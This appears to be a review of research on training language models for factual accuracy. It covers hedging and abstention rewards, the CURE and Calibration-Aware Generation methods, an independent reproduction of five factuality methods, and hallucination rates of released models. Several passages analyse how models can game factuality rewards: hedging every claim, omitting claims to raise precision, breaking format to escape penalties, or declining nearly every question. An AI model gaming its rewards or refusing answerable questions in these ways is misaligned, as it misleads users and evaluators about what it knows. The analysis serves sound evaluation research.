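The checker may ignore the hedge and check only the claim, such as "Hanna Verlund took her doctorate in 1958". If the claim is false, the hedged sentence is penalized as much as an unhedged one, so the model has no reason to hedge. If the reward also includes a judge's opinion, the model may learn to avoid hedges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that reward models learn this preference.

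The checker may instead leave a hedged sentence out of the score because evidence can't confirm a claim worded with "probably". Hedging a claim then has the same effect on precision as omitting it. If the model hedges the three unsupported claims in Verlund's biography, factual precision rises from 0.7 to 1.0, but the reader still gets the wrong years.

If the checker marks the hedged claim as true because 1958 was at least plausible, the model scores highest by hedging every claim. All ten claims then count as supported, and readers can no longer use "probably" to tell reliable claims from guesses.

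### Credit for "I don't know"

Short questions raise a simpler version of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual grading teaches models to guess. On most tests a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing a birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

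Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may put that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

They propose that each test state a confidence target $t$ in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

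$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer costs 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. At $t = 0.75$ the cost is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

The case rests on a proof and a survey of tests, with no training experiment to show that new grading rules would reduce hallucinations. It does apply to long answers, because a reward that only counts supported claims also encourages guessing by not penalizing wrong guesses. Factual precision has the opposite fault, since it doesn't penalize omissions. Binary RAR gave credit for admitting uncertainty on short questions, and Qwen3-8B then abstained far more often.

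### Hedges that help a reader decide

Leaving out a doubtful claim protects readers from a possible error but also withholds information that may well be right. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, give the example of a doctor reading a case report written by a model. If the report gives condition A with 60% confidence and mentions B and C as alternatives, the doctor can weigh the treatments. A confident wrong diagnosis would mislead the doctor, and a report that left out the diagnosis would not help.

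Band and colleagues therefore define good hedging by its effect on readers. Someone reads a long answer, is later asked a related question, and assigns a probability to each possible reply. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the probabilities match the outcomes. For example, 40% of the replies that the reader gives a 40% probability should be right. The definition doesn't need a fixed meaning for "probably" or "I think", because it depends only on what the reader concludes.

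In the first of two training stages, the base Llama 2 7B model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph should express about 90% confidence in Alt-J and 5% in Blur. Like FactTune-MC, this stage uses agreement between samples as a measure of confidence. Llama then learned to write such paragraphs directly.

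The second stage used reinforcement learning. A small model acted as the reader, estimating the probability of each answer to a trivia question from Llama's paragraph alone. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer, which penalized confident errors heavily. If the reader assigned the correct answer 60%, the reward was −0.51, and if it assigned 5%, the reward was −3.0.

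Band and colleagues compared this model with one they had trained for factual accuracy by reinforcement learning. Readers of the hedged paragraphs made forecasts that were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. On trivia questions, this held for both human readers and a language model simulating a reader. With simulated readers, it also held for science and biomedical questions, which the training had not covered.

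They then tested biographies of 500 people claim by claim. To score hedges, they had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, convert each one into a probability. It copied percentages directly and interpreted phrases with the help of a short list of probabilities that people had given such phrases in an earlier study. A separate check against Wikipedia showed which claims were right. This avoids the three bad choices above, because "probably 1958" counts as, say, a 70% claim.

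To the researchers' surprise, the model from the first stage made more accurate claims than the model trained for accuracy. They attribute this to its vaguer claims, which still count as correct. In a sample biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 designer, the accuracy-trained model gives a birth year and a dated list of jobs. The hedged version gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for "teams like Ferrari and McLaren" and expresses doubt about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so both options are wrong.

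### Why honest confidence scores best

Training a model to state its confidence requires a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating its confidence. Band and colleagues used a logarithmic score. Squared error, also called the Brier score, has the same property and is easier to work through. If the model states confidence $c$, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ when the claim is true and $c^2$ when it is false.

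Suppose 60% of claims of a certain kind, such as claims about when botanists earned their doctorates, are true. These are the average penalties for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The honest figure, 0.6, has the lowest penalty. For any chance $p$ of being true, the average penalty is

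$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability that the claim is true. The first term doesn't depend on $c$, but a model that chooses which claims to make can reduce it by picking ones that are almost certainly true.

The formula gives a weak signal against overconfidence when most of a model's claims are true. If 90% are true, stating a confidence of 1.0 instead of 0.9 raises the average penalty by only 0.01.

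Stated confidence can also be accurate on average without being useful. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of claims with similar stated confidence. If 70% of a model's claims are true and it marks each one 70%, this error is zero, but the reader can't tell which claims to doubt. AUROC would be 0.5, because true and false claims would get the same confidence.

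### A cost for every claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains models to attach a confidence to each claim. In its method, CURE, the model first reasons about the question and then writes a numbered list of claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the main setup, a program removes claims with a confidence below 0.8. The model writes the final answer from the remaining claims and puts the confidence after each one.

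Training started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Meta group's prompts. The model first learned the format from about 3,000 examples. VeriScore had checked the claims in these examples, and a larger Llama model had adjusted each claim's confidence to above 0.8 if it was supported, around 0.5 if the check was inconclusive and near 0 if it was unsupported. A round of GRPO then rewarded relevant claims that a checker could verify and that matched the model's own reasoning.

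The next stage trained only the confidences. For each prompt the model wrote four outputs, and Liu and Wang selected the one with the largest squared error. The larger Llama model corrected that output's confidences but left its claims unchanged, so the two versions differed only in confidence. DPO then trained the model to prefer the corrected version.

The last stage used GRPO to improve the claims. An output with $N$ claims earns

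$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \varepsilon)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the checker supports claim $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one in GRPO's clip. The updates skipped the words and numbers that express confidence, so that this stage would not undo the previous one.

Adding a claim with a chance $p$ of being true changes the expected reward by

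$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)(-\varepsilon) = p - \varepsilon$$

so a claim pays only if $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. This is the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Dividing the reward by $1-\varepsilon$ gives 1 point for a right claim and a cost of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ for a wrong one.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a claim that is 90% likely to be true adds 0.4 to the expected reward, and one that is 30% likely to be true subtracts 0.2. Verlund's biography has seven supported claims out of ten, so its reward is 7 − 5 = 2. Removing the three unsupported claims raises the reward to 3.5. The single sentence "Hanna Verlund was a Swedish botanist" makes two supported claims and gets a reward of 1, which is less than the full biography gets even with its unsupported claims.

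The value of a claim doesn't depend on the rest of the answer, unlike under factual precision and Binary RAR, so a model can keep adding claims as long as it knows more facts.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of $\varepsilon$, however. Liu and Wang used 0.6, which gives the biography 1.0 and the single sentence 0.8. Above 0.625, the single sentence would score higher, and at 1.0, no claim could receive a positive score.

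Fact-checker errors also change how likely a claim must be to be true before including it raises the expected reward. If the checker marks 90% of true claims and 30% of false claims as supported, this threshold falls from 60% to 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.6$.

CURE gives about 0.4 for every near-certain claim, so a model could raise its reward by adding irrelevant facts. CURE relies on a separate relevance check to prevent this, and gives −1 to any output that fails the check or breaks the format. But a list of ten claims with only two right earns 2 − 6 = −4, so on a difficult question an output that breaks the format can score higher than a well-formed one with mostly wrong claims.

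### Training confidence and accuracy together

Liu and Wang also tried to train both at once by adding a squared-error term to the GRPO reward, which gave

$$r = \sum_k \Big(z_k + 1 - (z_k - c_k)^2 - \varepsilon\Big)$$

About 95% of the confidences rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. Liu and Wang explain this partly by the growing share of correct claims, which made high confidence a safe choice. They also blame GRPO, which compares whole answers that make different claims, so the differences in reward depend mostly on which claims are right and little on confidence.

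Another weakness of the formula is that a penalty of $\varepsilon = 0.6$ no longer discourages bad claims. If the model reports its confidence honestly, a claim's expected reward is $1 + p^2 - \varepsilon$, which is then positive for any $p$. Even a claim that is certainly false earns 0.4 if the model gives it a confidence of 0.

On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, joint training with 16 answers per prompt raised the share of supported claims from 78.1% to 83.9% but raised AUROC only from 0.605 to 0.620. Separate training, with DPO for the confidences, reached 84.4% and 0.667. Separate training with GRPO for the confidences had an AUROC of only 0.602, so most of the AUROC improvement came from DPO.

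### What CURE gained and lost

These are the percentages of claims that the checker supported at each stage, next to the published results of the Meta group's method.

| | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta group's method | 77.1 | 79.4 | 47.1 |
| CURE, after format training | 78.1 | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| CURE, after confidence training | 82.5 | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| CURE, after training with the cost per claim | 84.4 | 90.2 | 65.9 |

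The confidence stage produced most of the gain, although it never rewarded the model for making better claims. Liu and Wang think this suggests that learning about uncertainty improves accuracy. A simpler explanation is that better confidence scores let the 0.8 cut-off remove more false claims. The per-claim penalty added 0.4 to 1.9 points.

CURE and the Meta group's method were not evaluated in the same way. Liu and Wang copied the Meta method's scores from its published paper. They also checked CURE on claims it had listed itself, whereas VeriScore extracted the claims from the Meta method's answers. A model that lists its own claims can phrase them to be easy to confirm. The abstract reports a gain of "up to 39.9%" on biographies, but this is a relative figure, and the difference in the table is 18.8 points.

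CURE's confidence estimates are still rough, with an AUROC of only 0.667 on FactBench. On biographies, its expected calibration error was 0.189, worse than the untrained model's 0.124, which Liu and Wang calculated using word probabilities as a measure of confidence. They attribute the untrained model's lower error to its uniformly low confidence on a test where it was usually wrong. Training Qwen3-4B with CURE raised its share of supported claims on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%, but the trained model reached only 24.6% on biographies.

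To measure lost content, Liu and Wang used FactRBench, which supplies reference claims for each question. They plotted the share of these claims that the answers covered against accuracy on the other three tests. The curve for $\varepsilon = 0.6$ had the best trade-off and stayed above both the starting model and the Meta group's method. Values of $\varepsilon$ near 1 made the answers cautious and incomplete. Raising the confidence cut-off also increased accuracy but reduced coverage, and users can change the cut-off without retraining.

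Such a count doesn't capture all of the loss. One of CURE's training prompts includes a worked example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886. It gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before, and 0.95 to the claim that they killed several. The final answer keeps only "several". Each version counts as one claim, so the vaguer one scores better, although "probably two" would have been more informative. With a cut-off of 0.8, CURE drops a claim that the model considers 60% likely, so in this setup it mostly leaves doubtful claims out instead of hedging them.

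### Exploring first and committing later

*Only Say What You Know* describes Calibration-Aware Generation, a method in which the model can explore doubtful ideas in its reasoning but labels each step as reliable or unreliable. The final answer should rest on the reliable steps.

To build the training data, the researchers collected a model's own reasoning and answers. VeriScore checked the claims in each reasoning step, and the step counted as reliable if the share of supported claims reached a threshold. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 to rewrite each answer, softening or omitting anything that depended on unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that the original reasoning and answer fully supported 96% of the rewrites.

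Models then learned from 5,000 such examples to write the labelled reasoning and the cautious answer in one pass. Smaller models went through a second stage, in which they wrote their own answers and learned to match the word probabilities of a larger model already trained this way.

An appendix derives the threshold. If committing to a true statement gains $u_1$ and committing to a false one loses $u_2$, it is best to commit when the statement's probability of being true is at least $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$. With a gain of $1-\varepsilon$ and a loss of $\varepsilon$, this rule is the same as CURE's. The labels are coarser than CURE's confidences, though, because a step with three true claims and one false one gets a single label.

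The table compares the method with the models that the researchers retrained with the VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR. It also gives the precision and recall behind each F1@K. All figures are averages over five tests.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
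| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| The same, with the second stage | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Calibration-Aware Generation | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The new method raised Qwen3-8B's precision by 10.6 points and lowered its recall by 6.4. The second stage recovered more than half of the lost recall. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain from whole answers did far worse, with an F1@K of 30.2, because a refused biography contains no supported claims.

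The two older rewards may have done poorly here because the retrained versions had too little training or different settings. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on biographies by about 30 percentage points, but in this retraining, its precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the new method works than that the older rewards fail.

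Recall also understates how much the answers shrank. The Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning became only 3% to 13% shorter. Recall stops rising at $K$ supported claims, so an answer that falls from 40 supported claims to 20 loses no recall if $K$ is 20. Some of the missing text was surely wrong or redundant, but recall doesn't measure how much of it was useful.

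Two tests suggest that the labels control what the model asserts. When Qwen3-14B trained on the same cautious answers without the labels, its F1@K on biographies fell from 54.7 to 48.1. The researchers also flipped labels at random in the reasoning. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter.

The final answers don't include confidence numbers, and the published scores don't separate softened claims from omitted ones. VeriScore grades softened claims by its usual rules, which again raises the question of how to score a claim hedged with "probably".

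### How readers take hedged answers

Band and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that hedges help people. Their readers made better calibrated forecasts from the hedged paragraphs. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and many of the hedges were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. Band and colleagues note that people and models may understand vaguer phrases differently.

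The evaluations of the two 2026 systems rely on automated scores, so they don't show whether the systems help readers make better decisions. CURE's answers put a claim number and a confidence after nearly every statement. The Haymarket example has more than a dozen of these annotations in a few paragraphs, and readers may skip them or find them tiring.

In models without this kind of training, hedges are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, which gives an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

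Models also rarely pointed out that a question left out whom or what it was about. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to such questions stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. Models hedged wrong answers to these questions about as often as wrong answers to complete questions, so the wording gave readers little warning that the model had guessed what they meant.

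## Whether the gains hold up in independent comparison and in released models

Liu and Wang compared CURE with the Meta group's older method by copying that method's scores from its paper. Such comparisons are unreliable because each group chooses its own starting model, prompts, evidence and checker.

These choices affect the scores even without any training. The Meta group measured Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's factual precision on biographies at 25.9% before factuality training. Amatya and colleagues measured the same model at 35.1% when they checked its claims against web search results, and at 14.0% when they used the subject's Wikipedia page. The 21-point difference between their two figures is as large as the gain on biographies that the Meta group reported from its training.

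Which of two methods looks better can also depend on whether papers report gains in percentage points or relative to the original error rate. On biographies, Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's error rate by 30 percentage points, or 40%, while FactTune-FS cut Llama-2's by 19 points, or 65%.

Several groups train and test with the same family of automated checker, which favours models that have learned what that checker accepts. Tian and colleagues also had people check some of the answers, but few later groups did.

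### Five methods run again

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods: FLAME, the Meta group's method, FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH. FactAlign, which Huang and Chen published in 2024, uses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. It also marks individual sentences. KnowRL and FAITH, both from 2026, train mainly on short questions. KnowRL uses GRPO. FAITH estimates from repeated samples whether the model knows an answer, adds the estimate to the prompt and trains with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

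| Method | Models in its paper | Main training signal | Main factuality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Llama-2 7B and 70B | Factual precision, plus ratings for following instructions | FActScore |
| FactAlign | gemma-2b, Llama-3-8B, Phi3-Mini | SAFE verdicts on answers and sentences | F1@100 with SAFE |
| Meta group's method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | VeriScore precision and a relevance judge | VeriScore |
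| KnowRL | Two 7B reasoning models | Right answers, refusals, and FActScore on the reasoning | Accuracy on attempted short questions |
| FAITH | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | A learned reward for matching the reference answer | Precision on questions the model is estimated to know |

The researchers first tried to repeat each result in its original setting, and none of the five reproduced in full. They wrote to all five groups about differences between the papers and the released code, but only the FAITH group had replied by publication.

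The retrained FLAME scored higher on biographies than the published model but was much less helpful. The retrained standard pipeline also scored higher than the published one (51.6 versus 42.3), so FLAME's lead over it shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points.

On 190 prompts, FactAlign's released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, and F1@100 rose from 41.5 to 44.1. But when Amatya and colleagues trained gemma-2b, a small Google model, for three rounds, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, whereas Huang and Chen's original paper reported a rise of 24.8. The new run left out the general preference data that FactAlign mixes into its training, and the original paper's run without that data showed no gain either. The gain therefore seems to depend on that data as well as on the factuality signal.

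KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, attempting a question earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, which beats declining only when $p$ is above two thirds. In the researchers' first four runs, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of the questions. It declined about 0.2% when they used both the preliminary fine-tuning and the learning rate described in the paper, which is a tenth of the learning rate in the released code.

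KnowRL's released model reproduced a published gain on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training. But it declined 93% of 500 questions, compared with 10% before training, and its number of right answers fell from nine to two.

The Meta group's method got the least complete test. Amatya and colleagues ran 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, far short of the published gain, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. Before the evaluation, the researchers had predicted a much smaller gain than the published one, and they present the result as evidence about the shortened training, not the full method.

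In an independent comparison, FAITH's reinforcement learning stage added 0.33 points of precision on average, compared with 1.20 for the matching version in the FAITH paper. The researchers had to leave out FAITH's final retrieval stage, which accounts for most of the published gain of about ten points. Their model almost never declined to answer, although its own estimates classed 17% to 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the data set.

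### One starting model and four tests

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave every version the same tests. VeriScore checked 495 biographies and 253 answers to requests from Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking subset of AlpacaEval. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

| Model | Biographies: precision | Biographies: supported claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | Alpaca-Fact: supported claims | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
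|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 12.0 | 61.8% | 19.9 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 62.1% | 18.2 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 59.8% | 18.1 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 58.2% | 20.8 | 40.3% |
| Meta group's method | 34.2% | 10.1 | 62.4% | 17.6 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 10.1% | 0.1 | 17.0% |

All five methods lowered the number of supported claims in biographies, and none raised precision by a statistically significant amount. FAITH's apparent lead on biographies comes from outputs about three words long, a style the model learned from FAITH's short reference answers.

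After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the Meta group's method beat the untrained model on biographies by only 1.7 points of F1@K, a significant lead. When they added one more model to the comparison, the median moved to 23, and with $K$ at 23 instead of 20 the lead was no longer significant.

The Meta group's method also made the model guess far more often. The untrained model declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, and the trained one declined 41%. Right answers rose from about 3% to 5% of all questions, while wrong ones rose from about 15% to 53%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning, so the loss came from that stage, not from reinforcement learning.

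The second training stage generally had little effect. On long answers, it changed precision and F1@K by less than three points for every method, whether it used reinforcement learning or a fixed data set. The Meta group had attributed about half of its gain in precision to that stage, so the shorter training may explain the small effect.

The shared test was also unfair to some of the methods. FLAME is designed to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but here the Llama-3.1 model learned from answers by Llama-2 70B. KnowRL and FAITH were trained on short questions but tested on long answers. The table is therefore good evidence that these methods don't easily produce gains on a small budget and outside their original settings, but weak evidence about what they can do with full training. The 70-billion-parameter FLAME run is the closest to a full replication, and it kept about half of the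 accuracy gain but not the helpfulness.

Amatya and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They used one 8-billion-parameter model, four English data sets and smaller training budgets than the original papers. They trained each method once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs. They did not rerun Binary RAR or CURE.

### Scores that move more than the methods do

The same study tested how much the scores vary when the same answers are scored again. In two runs, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

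F1@K also depends on which models are compared, because they determine $K$. The untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 44.2 with $K = 5$ and 33.1 with $K = 29$. Two papers that compare different sets of models can therefore report scores 11 points apart for the same text.

Changing the evidence had the largest effect. Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the biography claims that web search had supported. With web search, FLAME and the Meta group's method scored slightly below the untrained model on precision. With Wikipedia, they scored above it, significantly so for the Meta group's method. This may be because training on one kind of evidence favours claims of a particular type, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

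Precision scores also depend on how answers with no claims are counted. VeriScore found no claims in many of FAITH's one-word answers to Alpaca-Fact requests, and the researchers gave those answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out raises FAITH's precision from 10.1% to 78.1%. On short questions, replacing GPT-4o with the open model GPT-OSS-120B as the judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades, although the large losses remained.

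In the audit of 300 claims, the two human annotators agreed 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their verdict 84% of the time, which makes it hard to blame the verifier alone. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

When the researchers scored every model's answers with each training reward, FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than those of the model trained with that reward. So a checker used in a training reward and one used in a test can give conflicting results on the same answers, even when both are meant to measure truth.

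### What developers disclose about training

Baichuan's report on Baichuan-M3 describes training a full-size model with a claim-level factuality penalty and gives the penalty's formula. The papers from Meta and Xiaomi researchers describe experiments on small models, which don't show that either company trains its products this way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a much more general account. Its training section says that the model learns through reinforcement learning to think before it answers, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but mentions no factuality reward or checker for individual claims. OpenAI may use either without describing it, so outsiders can't tell whether any improvement in Astra's accuracy comes from methods like those in the research papers.

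The card's section on hallucinations covers only measurement. OpenAI ran Astra on de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measured how often Astra's new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, but OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart. It warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because the test uses only conversations with reported errors.

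Shorter answers could improve both measures, but Astra's probably weren't much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. On HealthBench, Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters and Sol's 1,764, although those prompts differ from the ones used for the two measures.

Anthropic also tests for hallucinations before release. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on factual hallucinations, factual hallucinations in other languages, and questions with false premises. These are also tests of a finished model, so they don't show what reward was used to train it.

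### Hallucination figures for released models

OpenAI's most recent result is a drop in accuracy. On 29 October 2026 the company updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna from August. OpenAI again published the error rates only in a chart. On HealthBench, the answers became about 12% shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. Shorter answers are often more accurate, as in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, but this update made answers both shorter and less accurate.

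Older OpenAI system cards include error rates. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access graded the answers. A low error rate per claim still leaves many long answers with a mistake. If every claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims would contain an error about 15% of the time.

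The same comparison gave GPT-5 Thinking a rate of 1.1%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, however, it reported that 9.6% of GPT-5's claims and 12.9% of GPT-4o's were incorrect, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). The figures come from different system cards and apparently from different versions of GPT-5, so the difference between 9.6% and 0.8% doesn't show progress over the following months.

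Some announcements give only relative changes. OpenAI claimed in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. Claimer's *Public evidence library* notes that the prompts were OpenAI's own. Without the starting rate, a reader can't work out how many errors remain. Google has promised lower hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but T3's *Google's new AI model cuts hallucinations and promises faster responses* gives no figure.

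One kind of error, the invented academic reference, seems to have become rare. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by *Nature*, that repeated old prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and an invented reference is easier to detect than a wrong date in a biography.

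Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs an independent test of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, which measures whether a model can answer correctly and whether it declines when it can't. It uses the grading from Kalai and colleagues' proposal with a confidence target of 0.5, so a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds. Scores run from −100 to 100, and in November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

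A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised question set without some of the easiest questions, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest at 4%.

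Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all questions. If the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the published figures imply that Carbon gets about 59 of 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 36. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its score implies about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate near 69%. When Fable doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part.

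A model can therefore get a very low hallucination rate by knowing little and declining often. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1%. Anthropic's own results point to the same trade-off. On questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, which left its net score slightly lower.
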